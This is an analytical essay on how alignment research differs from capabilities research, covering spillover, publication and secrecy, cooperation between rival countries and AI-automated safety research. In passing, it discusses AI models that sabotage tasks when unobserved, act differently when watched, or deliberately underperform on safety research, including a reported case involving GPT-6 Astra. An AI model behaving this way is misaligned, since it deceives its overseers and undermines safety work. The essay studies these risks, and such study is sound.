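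The remaining objection is that most machine learning research belongs in neither category. Ngo calls this work applications research, because it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalise very far. Before GPT-3, for example, many researchers tuned small networks for single language tasks, and larger general models soon made much of that work obsolete. Ngo thinks some published comparisons of the number of capabilities researchers with the number of alignment researchers are very misleading, because they overlook how common applications research is. Adding a third category would fix this problem, but it would still be difficult to predict the effects of research and to agree on their value.

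Defining alignment by its effects can also make it far too broad. Some early writers at MIRI used "alignment" for the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. A critic pointed out that this would cover basic physics. If some high-energy experiment could cause a catastrophe, finding this out and telling the AI would make a good outcome more likely, but hardly anyone would call that work alignment research.

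### Sorting research by its aim

A commenter on Ngo's post preferred to draw the line by people's goals, defining alignment research as work aimed primarily at making AI aligned and capabilities research as work aimed primarily at making AI more capable. The commenter wanted many of the people who think daily about how to train human-level AI to start asking instead whether that AI would be aligned if their colleagues succeeded and applied the standard alignment techniques, and how to improve the odds. The commenter cared much less about whether someone already working on safety switched safety topics.

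Ngo replied with two awkward cases. A researcher who simply wants to understand how neural networks work, which is roughly the goal of many interpretability researchers, isn't primarily trying to make AI aligned. But someone who designs a training run for one of the world's strongest models in order to study it for safety would count as an alignment researcher. Ngo suspected that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way.

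He also argued that science works best when people judge the research rather than the motives behind it. Breakthroughs have often come from scientists the establishment disliked. If alignment research means whatever people with the right motives do, a community can easily end up favouring its own members, and grants will go to applicants who know the right phrases.

The commenter accepted that research done purely out of curiosity about networks is basic science, not alignment or capabilities research. But the definition was meant as advice about what to work on, and motives are convenient for that purpose because people usually state them openly and researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term effects of their work. The commenter agreed that funders should ask whether a proposal looks useful for alignment, whatever its author intends.

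Ngo's main example was Chris Olah, who he thinks has done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. Under the commenter's definition, someone could read all of Olah's interpretability papers and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher. Ngo thought Olah's unusual interest in networks for their own sake helped explain his contribution, since similar curiosity seems to have driven Darwin and Newton. Ngo would rather an interpretability team hire someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares deeply about safety but finds the networks dull.

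Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, would make the opposite choice. He admired Sam Marks's work and thought Marks achieved more than most interpretability researchers because he tried to make interpretability techniques useful, though he conceded that Marks builds on the findings of people who had no such aim. Habryka, drawing on his own detailed view of the alignment problem, went further and called Olah's work approximately irrelevant to alignment, or about as relevant as the work of top capabilities researchers, who also have to understand how to make systems better. Two people who had read the same papers and took the danger seriously therefore disagreed completely about whether the best-known interpretability research was helping.

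A researcher's aim is a reasonable guide to what they will do next. If an experiment produces something unexpected, a safety researcher is more likely to pursue its implications for safety, and a capabilities researcher is more likely to build a product from it. The aim is much less useful for predicting what other people will do with a published result. The researchers behind RLHF wanted to align AI, but customers wanted the resulting model too. Classifying research by aim would also put the same kind of scaling-law formula in different categories depending on who fitted it, since OpenAI's safety team says it wanted forecasts and DeepMind's team wanted the best model for its budget.

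### Sorting research by whether AI does what people intend

In 2023 someone argued on a discussion forum that alignment and capability can't be cleanly separated even as properties of a system. Alignment is commonly defined as getting an AI to do what its programmer or user intends. People who build chess programs intend them to win, so a program that wins more games is both more capable and better aligned. The writer added that GPT-4's answers match users' intentions better than GPT-3's, mainly because GPT-4 had more computing power. By this reasoning, designing faster chips would also count as alignment research.

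The usual answer separates what an AI is trying to do from how well it can do it. Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants, whether or not it knows how. Suppose a chess program's owner wants it to win. If it tries to win but overlooks a fork, it is aligned but not very good at chess. A second program could win in twenty moves but plays for a draw, because it has learned that people keep the app open longer when games drag on. It is good at chess but not aligned with an owner who wants it to win. A faster chip might help the first program play better, but it wouldn't make the second try to win.

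This keeps the two properties apart but makes one of them hard to observe. The two programs may look the same to someone who has only a list of lost games. The distinction matters most for systems that might hide their aims, and drawing it in those cases depends on the kind of understanding that a science of learned cognition is meant to provide.

The same writer also counted a 2018 experiment on debate by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei as a gain in capability. A weak judge had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, each trying to convince the judge of a different answer, it was right 88.9% of the time. But ordinary programs could already recognise whole digits almost perfectly, so the debate didn't produce a better digit reader. It improved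 a weak judge's ability to get the truth out of systems that could see more than it could. Because a higher score isn't always a gain in capability, it helps to ask who became able to do what.

One reply to the 2023 argument conceded more than necessary. If "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or company, then alignment research is by definition part of capabilities research, but a very small part. Chips, programming tools, better optimisers and the transformer all made AI more useful without changing what any AI was trying to do.

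The reply then described a problem that developers can leave unsolved and still make money. Suppose future AI learns somewhat like a human brain, with built-in drives that play the role of hunger or pain. Developers would have to work out which drives produce an honest and kind AI. They could build a competent AI without knowing this, since some people with no compassion are very good at making and carrying out plans. Such an AI would be profitable only while its owners could control it.

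The questioner correctly objected that leading companies were already working hard to make chatbots honest and cooperative, so "does what people intend" is a poor guide to which work needs extra help. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) urges readers to ask whether reported progress on alignment concerns products or a superintelligence. It argues that aligning products may help with aligning a superintelligence, but that any successful plan must eventually solve the harder problem. Companies have a commercial incentive to fund alignment that customers notice, and much less incentive to find out whether the same methods will still work on a system that understands its situation better than its overseers do. Researchers can ask whether a project helps answer that question, but nobody can yet say where those methods stop working, so the distinction doesn't give a clear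 boundary between alignment and capabilities research.

### Ngo's two axes

Ngo doesn't think people can sort projects one at a time by their effects, so he looks for general traits that make research valuable for preventing misalignment. He proposes two such traits, a focus on the worst case and a scientific approach.

Most machine learning research tries to improve average performance. Alignment researchers mainly want to prevent a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare and occur mostly when the model expects nobody to notice. Suppose a model handles a million programming tasks, makes honest mistakes in 100,000 of them and deliberately sabotages one. A researcher who cuts the honest mistakes by a tenth raises the success rate from 90% to 91%. The sabotaged task might be the one that mattered, but a researcher who prevents the sabotage raises the success rate by only 0.0001 percentage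 points, which no benchmark would detect.

Ngo compares alignment research with computer security. Ideally, software engineers would build security into everything they write, but it takes different skills and rarely happens unless some team makes it a main priority. Very principled capabilities research might likewise help with alignment in theory, but researchers are under a lot of pressure to accept worse worst-case performance in exchange for better average performance. Improving the worst case is also difficult in itself. Researchers can attack a model to find its failures, but they will only find the ones their attacks are good enough to trigger. Proving that a model can't fail would require a mathematical definition of the failure, which Ngo thinks is still some breakthroughs away for any interesting kind of failure.

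His other trait, a scientific approach, underlies the science-of-cognition framing. Soares also wants such a science, and *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes interpretability as early groundwork for it.

But Ngo immediately narrows the framing, saying that "trying to scientifically understand deep learning" is too broad a test of whether research will help with alignment. He expects most of the science of optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights, to help in designing better optimisers but to reveal much less about the trained models. He wants research on cognition, meaning what goes on inside a model, rather than on behaviour.

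Ngo takes this distinction from the history of psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists couldn't study mental states and should only describe how animals and people respond to rewards and punishments. Noam Chomsky objected that people understand and produce endless sentences they have never met, which a list of learned responses can't explain. Jane Goodall and others, watching animals in the wild, recorded tool use and struggles for power that didn't fit the theory either. Psychologists eventually went back to studying minds alongside behaviour. Ngo thinks machine learning is now about where psychology was in the 1950s. Researchers concentrate on how training data leads to behaviour, which works well for narrow tasks. But when a model behaves consistently across many tasks, its next action becomes harder to predict without some idea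 of its goals.

This choice raises the risk of spillover. Ngo expects the big breakthroughs in a science of cognition to be simple and easy to recognise, more like a new theory in physics than a huge program that someone has to check line by line. He is therefore optimistic that AI could do some of the research and people could verify it. But the same simplicity would make the results easy for a capabilities team to adopt.

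Another writer has proposed defining alignment science by behaviour rather than cognition, as the study of "behavioral invariants", properties of a system's behaviour that stay the same across situations. The writer argues that people probably won't have the resources to understand a superintelligence completely, but might still establish that certain properties hold and are enough to keep it safe. This differs from Ngo's view less than it seems to, because researchers would usually need to know something about the mechanism that produces a property to know that it will hold in situations nobody has tested.

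### The table and the spectrum

Ngo combines the two traits in a table, with a middle column for work that prepares for fairly bad cases. The entries include adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to make them fail, and AI control, which is the attempt to prevent harm even from a model working against its developers. The table also includes concept-based interpretability, which looks inside a network for concepts people already have, and agent foundations, MIRI's original field, which is the mathematical theory of what it means to have goals and act on them.

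| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

He then defines capabilities research as work close to the top left corner and alignment research as work close to the bottom right, with everything else in between. He gives no numbers, but counting steps down and to the right from "Scaling" gives an order. RLHF and optimisation science are one step away. Adversarial robustness, scalable oversight and concept-based interpretability are two steps away, which is halfway. AI control and mechanistic interpretability are three steps away, and agent foundations is four.

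Ngo calls the exact placements subjective. For example, he put adversarial robustness under engineering because the defences that work best are hacky, even though researchers have studied the attacks rigorously. In the discussion, he also agreed that a topic's place on the spectrum should depend partly on how feasible the research is. Otherwise, the definition would encourage people to work on the most abstract topics, whether or not anyone can make progress on them.

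Ngo expects the table to change. The typical attack on a model used to be a picture that fooled an image classifier, and is now a jailbreak that gets a language model to ignore its developers' instructions. It may later be an input that makes a model actively try to cause harm. Ngo hopes the fields near the bottom right will merge into a science of artificial values, and that the whole table may one day become a single science of cognition covering animals, people and machines. At that point the science-of-cognition framing would be correct about alignment, but the table would no longer distinguish alignment from any other research.

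### Mechanisms, single failures and people

In a later review of the post, another alignment researcher agreed with the direction of both axes but would describe them differently. The reviewer would replace the distinction between cognition and behaviour with one between research that explains underlying mechanisms and research that records surface regularities. These distinctions often match, but someone can study a network's internals and learn only that turning up a certain setting improves performance, without learning why.

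The reviewer would contrast fragile methods with robust ones, instead of the average case with the worst case. A fragile method works if people can tolerate failures, because they can correct the system after each one until they are satisfied. They need a robust method when they can't tolerate even one failure. The cap on the length of Bing conversations was a fragile fix, but it was good enough because an insulted user is not a catastrophe. This wording avoids the term "average", which means little until somebody specifies which situations to average over. It also allows for rare failures that have a systematic cause. Extra checks will gradually catch the failures of a model that misbehaves at random in one task in a thousand, but they may never catch any if the model misbehaves only in the one task in a thousand where nobody is checking.

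The reviewer's most substantial addition is that alignment involves two parties, the AI and the people it is meant to align with, who are often confused about what they want or what would count as an undesirable side effect. Research on the AI alone addresses only half of the problem, so the reviewer wants a theory of agents that applies to both. The reviewer also asks for precision, but points to scaling laws as evidence that precision isn't enough, since they make exact predictions without explaining the mechanism.

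These amendments make the proposal clearer about spillover. The reviewer accepts that research into mechanisms, robust methods and precise theories will usually help capabilities too. But surface regularities and fragile methods are often enough to make AI more capable, and are unlikely to be enough to align it, so a field that has only those will probably get capability without alignment. This is a reason to prefer deeper research even if all of it also helps capabilities.

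The reviewer would once have added an argument about spillover, that researchers should begin with the parts of a theory of agents that don't immediately allow anyone to build an agent, just as someone assembling a dangerous machine should fit the dangerous parts last. The reviewer now thinks there may not be time for this unless campaigns to pause AI are massively successful.

### Does the table predict spillover?

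The cases in this report offer a rough test. The steps below are counted from the capabilities corner of Ngo's table. He doesn't place scaling laws or the study of induction heads in it, so their positions are this report's interpretation of his categories.

| Research | Steps from "Scaling" (0–4) | Spillover so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | 0–1 | Possibly large, if they persuaded companies to spend more |
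| Optimiser theory | 1 | Ngo expects its main use to be better optimisers |
| RLHF | 1 | Estimates range from days to two months or more |
| Induction heads | 2–3 | A small contribution to later model designs |
| Agent foundations | 4 | None that MIRI knew of in 2018 |

The order in Ngo's table is about right, but that isn't strong evidence, because he drew it up in 2024, when the results of scaling and RLHF were already known. The research with the least spillover has also had the least effect of any kind, and agent foundations may have stayed harmless because hardly anyone has found a use for it. Although agent foundations is in the corner of the table furthest from capabilities research, Ngo lists it among the examples of alignment work that might advance capabilities, since MIRI kept its results private for that reason.

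The two axes also seem to serve different purposes. There is good reason to expect less spillover from worst-case research, because most customers and benchmarks reward average performance. In the invented example, a team that wants a better programming model gains almost nothing from preventing the one act of sabotage. Some spillover is still possible, since a company might win a cautious customer by showing that it had prevented such acts.

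A similar mechanism is harder to find for the study of cognition. Understanding what a network computes helps anyone who wants to change it, for whatever purpose. Goodfire's probes belong in the bottom row, and the company used them to make ordinary answers more accurate. Ngo names activation steering as a way that interpretability could bring out more capable behaviour. Soares predicts that close study of networks will reveal inefficiencies before it reveals aims, which applies to this row more than to any other. Studying cognition makes research more relevant to alignment, but it offers little protection against spillover unless researchers also choose questions about rare and dangerous behaviour.

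Optimiser theory is also a difficult case for the cognition axis. Ngo plausibly claims that most of it will produce better optimisers, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the training process determines which structures form inside a network, and therefore whether the network learns the intended behaviour or a shortcut. If they are right, a theory of training could be essential for alignment even though it doesn't directly describe a finished model's cognition, and someone who followed the table strictly would fund too little of it. An optimiser paper is better judged by whether it explains which solution training reaches or only how fast training gets there.

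The table works better for individual questions than for whole fields. Kaplan and colleagues studied how average loss falls with model size. Engels, Baek and colleagues used the same general method to study how often a weak overseer would lose control of a stronger model. Both produced scaling laws, but the first study belongs near the capabilities corner and the second well away from it. OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalisation project is a less obvious example. The team trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence, and measured how much of the strong models' accuracy this training recovered. That turned a question about controlling an AI that might not cooperate into one about average accuracy. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo writes that he had thought the project unpromising from the start because it stayed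 within the concepts of mainstream machine learning. Another researcher recalled that this was deliberate, so that mainstream researchers could contribute.

### No sharp line, no difference, no justification

Arguments about the boundary often slide between three claims that need separate evidence.

No sharp line divides alignment research from capabilities research. RLHF, for example, can count as both. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post aimed partly at capabilities researchers, treats the overlap as an opportunity and suggests projects that would advance both. Even under a narrow definition of alignment research, people disagree about which work counts. *PSA*, a 2026 post which holds that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, counts only the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It classes AI control and "AI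 science" as indirect work, but leaves open whether understanding misalignment should partly count. AI science is central to the field when alignment is treated as a science of learned cognition. One critic asked why the post included an ambitious and speculative form of interpretability but left out people who build on existing interpretability tools.

Alignment and capabilities research can still differ usefully in degree. Research on making chips faster and research on whether models behave differently when nobody is watching could each have some effect on the other's goal, but almost everyone would agree that the second is closer to alignment. Ngo's spectrum captures this difference, even if people argue about everything in the middle. The science-of-cognition framing blurs the middle because it brings in basic research that could advance either alignment or capabilities. The more seriously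 people take the idea of a single science of networks, the more work falls in the middle.

Ngo is still critical of the term. He thinks *Defining alignment research* is underrated, because people who don't know what they mean by "alignment research" easily become confused about what the field is for. By 2026 he was comparing alignment researchers with the machine learning community of the 2010s, which struggled with the idea of instructing an AI in words because it thought of goals as reward functions. He believes real progress comes from developing new concepts until they can replace the old ones. A commenter objected that researchers can do useful experiments on deceptive models without first settling the meaning of "alignment". The commenter is right about experiments, which need only a clear definition of the behaviour they measure, but a policy that treats "alignment research" as a special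 category does need to say what belongs in it.

Even if the line were perfectly sharp, calling a paper alignment research would not be enough to justify it. A paper could be pure alignment research by every definition above and still do more harm by bringing dangerous AI closer than it did good, or duplicate something a company was about to publish. One proposal is to judge research instead by whether it has a real chance of reducing the risk from AI, and whether markets, governments or ordinary scientific curiosity would have got it funded anyway. By that test, some alignment work on chatbot honesty would not need charitable funding, but a study of how optimisers choose between an intended solution and a shortcut might deserve it even though it looks like ordinary machine learning.

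## What should researchers do with results that help both sides?

Suppose an interpretability researcher solves superposition, the puzzle of how networks store more concepts than they have neurons. The finding makes it much easier to check what a model is planning. Companies can also use it to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power. The researcher could post it online, show it to a few colleagues first, or keep it inside a group that has promised not to exploit it. Some people in the field would say the important decision came earlier, when the researcher chose the project.

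### Keeping results inside a trusted group

Soares favours what he calls research closure, in which members of a group share results freely with each other but not with outsiders, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. If he could arrange it by magic, he would have a large interpretability community work this way until people understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

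His actual request in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* is more modest. He wants researchers to keep insights private only if they could significantly advance the frontier. He grants that this would slow research down and hold back a field he wants to see grow, and he leaves the decision to the researchers. He also thinks it's much more important that people stop publishing straightforward capabilities research. In principle, publishing could bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the odds of surviving it, but he suspects that in practice it doesn't improve them.

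Soares's network would connect many organisations, whereas MIRI's 2018 policy closed off a single one. Members of the network would therefore still get criticism of their results from people who hadn't worked on them.

Another supporter of closure thought Anthropic's work on transformer circuits was excellent but that publishing it had probably done harm. This surprised Neel Nanda, who thought good public work draws in researchers who go on to do useful interpretability. The supporter answered that it also draws in people who design architectures, such as Hyena's inventors, and preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops.

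### Showing it to a few people first

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, proposed a compromise in 2023. They treat publication as a series of steps: a private document for a few trusted colleagues, a post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, a public preprint, and a paper at a major conference. Each step reaches more readers, but a smaller share of them care about alignment. Risky work would start with the private document, while most other work would be made public immediately.

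They argue that most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems, and a private document can reach much of that community. Wider publication mainly helps the field grow and researchers build careers. It's also very hard to undo, and sharing at one level can lead to sharing at a wider one. Nanda's work on grokking, for example, spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

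Because a few findings have most of the impact, Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan expect a few publishing decisions to matter far more than the rest. Those decisions are hard to recognise. They guessed that basic insights into how networks work carry the most risk and that detection methods such as probes carry less. Three years later, Goodfire used probes to provide a reward for training. This shows that a method that seemed safe can become risky after publication, though it doesn't make every paper on probes dangerous.

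Researchers have reasons to withhold some work even if it has no value for capabilities. If they publish every test for deception, a company might train its models to pass those tests. A future model might also read about them. If these arguments are right, researchers should be most careful with the details of safety tests, which a list of capability risks might omit.

### Publishing nearly everything, or choosing other work

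Ngo would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research. He thinks many other things are more worrying than publishing it, and suspects that people who object are following a rule against contributing to capabilities more than they are estimating consequences. He is sceptical of applying new rules of that kind to such complicated decisions.

Nanda cares more about which research people do in the first place. He thinks that if publishing a result would do net harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wants researchers to admire a correct explanation of a model more than a higher score, and he would be sad to see interpretability researchers compete to make models better. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thinks the indirect effects are too hard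 to track, and that trying would paralyse a field that still isn't very good at its job. He especially wants newcomers to stop worrying, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous breakthrough.

Nanda calls superposition, the opening example, one of the biggest open problems in interpretability, and thinks understanding it better is well worth the spillover.

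Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, would often avoid work that is too risky to publish, because other people may misuse or copy it and there is usually something more reliably good to do. If somebody has to do risky work, he wants it to be people who don't stand to profit from it. He also sees a special reason to publish methods that give up some performance to make a network easier to understand.

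Nanda's and Casper's advice would prevent some of these dilemmas. But researchers choose projects before they know the results, so they will still sometimes find something unexpected and have to decide who should see it.

### The costs of caution

*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a mockingly titled post from October 2023, argues that fear of speeding up AI was making alignment researchers less effective. It distinguishes laws that slow down everyone, agreements between companies, and "individual withdrawal", in which worried people quit AI jobs or keep their research to themselves. Of the three, only withdrawal removes the worried people and leaves everyone else in place.

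Suppose 10 of the 100 researchers at a company worry about catastrophic risk, and all 10 resign. The company loses a tenth of its research staff until it replaces them. It also loses everyone who would have argued for delaying a dangerous model. The post adds that governments listen to warnings from leading AI researchers partly because those researchers helped build the technology. If everyone who worried had left the field, the remaining experts would tell governments there was nothing to worry about.

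Withholding alignment research has a more direct drawback, because the people who build the strongest systems can't apply work they haven't seen. The post also argues that promising alignment work will always have implications for capabilities, so a researcher who avoids every such topic may avoid the ones most likely to solve the problem.

The post quotes someone who had followed MIRI's secrecy rules. The group feared that Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers, and through them to OpenAI. Looking back, this person felt that the group had too little evidence for that fear and should have shared more. This is one person's judgement, but there are few other reports from people who have kept their research secret.

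The post is weakest on the benefits. It asks readers to guess how much all this withdrawal slows AI down and whether the delay is worth what is lost. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models made a difference of a few days, which gives some idea of the scale. Withholding most papers would presumably delay AI by much less, though withholding a rare finding that cuts companies' computing costs by nine tenths could delay it by far more.

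One commenter acknowledged most of these drawbacks but wanted people to weigh them case by case, and described one situation in which silence is clearly right. If an idea is so central that anyone who builds powerful AI must eventually discover it, an alignment researcher can think about it privately, wait for someone else to publish it, and then discuss follow-up work openly. That premise alone doesn't settle whether to publish, though people more often use it to defend publication, since the idea will come out anyway. If the idea would otherwise appear in six months, publishing it now gives both alignment and capabilities researchers six extra months with it, so the decision depends on which group would use that time better. The commenter found such decisions stressful and never learned whether they had been right, but still thought them far better than a blanket policy.

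The harm done by secrecy also depends on what people keep secret. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* pointed out that interpretability produces software as well as ideas, and that software gets good because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. A small group can develop an idea, but it can't easily replace all those users. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months ahead of where they would otherwise be after five years, if that meant nearly everyone who trained a model could look inside it and did.

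### Who would enforce the promise?

Supporters of closure have suggested confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, and a forum off the public internet. One supporter suggested a website where researchers choose who can read their work and readers sign a promise not to use it for capabilities without permission, but couldn't picture it working. When asked for examples of closure across several organisations, this supporter had none and settled for keeping results within one research group.

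Confidentiality is the easier half of the promise to check. If a private paper turns up on a public website, somebody must have leaked it. But suppose a member of the network reads a private paper about superposition, changes jobs a year later, and suggests an unusually efficient architecture. Nobody could easily tell whether the idea came from the paper, and the researcher might not know either.

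Independent researchers would have particular trouble joining a network that admits only people its members already trust. They often become known by publishing, so such a network would favour people with connections. Somebody would also have to decide when to admit an unknown applicant, and applicants who planned to misuse the results would have good reason to seem sincere.

A bigger problem arises when a company that builds frontier models makes the discovery. Secrecy would keep the result from competitors and outside safety researchers, but not from the people building the company's models, just as it wouldn't have kept scaling laws from the team behind GPT-3. Anthropic's old publication policy had the same limit, because a rule about publication leaves a company free to use what it finds. Real secrecy would require the company to withhold a profitable discovery from its own capabilities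 teams, and outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

Some people might prefer a careful company to use the discovery, since a method that made its models both safer and stronger could put it ahead of careless rivals. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post liked this prospect but warned that an alignment group could suddenly have all the responsibilities of a capabilities leader. The group would need a plan for that before making the discovery.

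### Sharing between rival countries

Governments face a similar choice, but they also worry that a shared result might help a rival more than it helps them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks. Joint safety research could advance capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or let a rival do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

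The risks vary a lot between kinds of research. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used could help two countries check that both are obeying a treaty, without helping either train a better model. Agreed procedures for reporting accidents mostly record what both sides already know. Shared software for running safety experiments is riskier, because people can often use it for capabilities experiments too. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may reveal sensitive information about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge verification and shared procedures to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out either of those.

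They also describe an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which stop unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the bombs. These devices were useful to a rival only for safety, whereas RLHF, which Bucknall and colleagues give as an example of spillover, made the product itself better.

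Verification has its own risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how its security works, a mathematical proof about a system might uncover properties its developers didn't know about, and a partner might build a secret way to cheat into the tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against cheating by developing the tools publicly and paying people to find flaws, so here openness makes the research safer. They don't assess interpretability as a separate area, but their reasoning is less favourable to it, because its purpose is to find out things that nobody knew, whereas a verification tool can confirm a claim both sides already know about.

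The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes "areas of mutual interest", meaning results that developers would want to share even with competitors. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The paper came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed research priorities. They included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

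Their first example is a risk threshold, a level of danger at which developers agree to act. They also list some risk evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share. The two positions are compatible if countries share the threshold and keep the test private. Two governments could agree that no company should release a model that substantially helps with cyberattacks, without showing each other the prompts that elicited such help.

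### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing part of this research, so a developer also has to decide which kinds of research to train them for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that some research is easier to automate because its results are easier to judge. The easiest tasks have a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run. In ordinary science people check ideas against experiments, and in mathematics they check proofs. In conceptual research, such as deciding whether an argument about the goals of a superintelligence is sound, they mostly have to rely on thinking and arguing.

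Capabilities research has many tasks with a clear score. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as ordinary science, which people are fairly good at judging, and proposes automating that part first. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, and people could use the results to automate the conceptual part of alignment research.

Whether alignment gains or loses from automation depends on which kind of research speeds up first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from early 2026, scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors. A score of 10 means that a factor strongly favours a speed-up. Averaging the areas on each side gives these figures:

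| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Work is routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| AI has plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Success is easy to check | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress needs labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| AI has little reason to sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
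| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research comes out ahead, and the result doesn't depend heavily on any one weight. Safety would tie if the weight of the row on computing power were slightly more than doubled, and capabilities would stay narrowly ahead even without the row on checking success. The scores are less reliable than the arithmetic because they combine one person's judgements, after about a week's thought, with ratings from three chatbots.

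The forecast's score for alignment theory already looks doubtful. It rates theory as the hardest area to speed up, largely because progress in theory is hard to judge. But if researchers can turn part of the theory into mathematics, a computer can check the proofs. In May 2026 another writer expected AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, which no longer looks like a bold prediction. The same writer complained that hardly anyone was building tools to turn large amounts of computing power into mathematics useful for safety.

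There is little direct evidence about which side has gained more so far. Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) that it was unclear whether AI had raised productivity differently in safety teams and other teams. They recommended that companies find out through staff surveys and tests of AI on both kinds of research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. But METR grouped respondents by job, not by whether they worked on safety, and it suspects that some answers are too high. In an earlier experiment, people overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

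One safety researcher's experience hints at the cause. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, the researcher reported that AI agents had suddenly become more useful, and thought the gain depended mostly on how conceptual the work was. An update two months later lowered the estimate to perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the speed of a year earlier. The project had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. This supports the forecast's emphasis on clear feedback. It also suggests that a shortage of computing power may slow safety research more than the forecast assumes, at least when the research needs realistic models.

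AI might also do worse at safety research on purpose. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra had secretly underperformed on safety research tasks. If that becomes common, alignment could fall behind capabilities even where alignment results are easy to check.

The obvious remedy is to give safety research more tasks with a clear score, and in November 2026 frmsaul proposed a large public benchmark that would do this. Companies would compete to build the AI that is best at safety research, and people could see which models to trust with which tasks. The benchmark might also expose deliberate underperformance, since a model that did much worse on safety research than on similar capabilities research would look suspicious.

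Training AI on these tasks could easily improve it at capabilities research. An AI that learns to design an experiment, fix the code and interpret the results can use those skills for alignment or capabilities research. frmsaul acknowledges this but isn't very worried, because so much money and talent already go into capabilities that the extra effect should be small. Carlsmith responds similarly to worries about spillover from automating safety work.

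This argument is reasonable if the tasks add a little more of something companies already have, but much weaker if they teach a skill that the companies' own training lacks, so the choice of tasks matters. Practice at auditing games, in which researchers secretly give a model a bad goal and other researchers or an AI have to discover it, should mostly help with auditing. But frmsaul's examples also include reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, where a model rarely gets feedback on whether it has done well. Developers already want to solve that problem to train more capable agents, so a benchmark with many tasks like it would do much of the capabilities teams' work.

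Companies could also favour safety without inventing new tasks. The early 2026 forecast suggests that a developer could use each new model only for safety research during its first month, or reserve a fixed share of its computing power for automated safety work. Either would give safety a head start without keeping findings secret. However, only the developer could do this, and a month's delay would put it at a disadvantage against competitors.

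The forecast's advice to safety researchers conflicts more sharply with keeping research closed. The advice is to publish internal notes, failed experiments and even recordings of brainstorming sessions, so that AI can learn how to do safety research. A closed group would most want to protect these unguarded records, and a future model could learn from them how people plan to test it. A company could train its AI on private notes instead. But if it uses the same model for capabilities research, the model can apply what it learned from the notes to that work too, even if everyone who wrote them has kept their promise.
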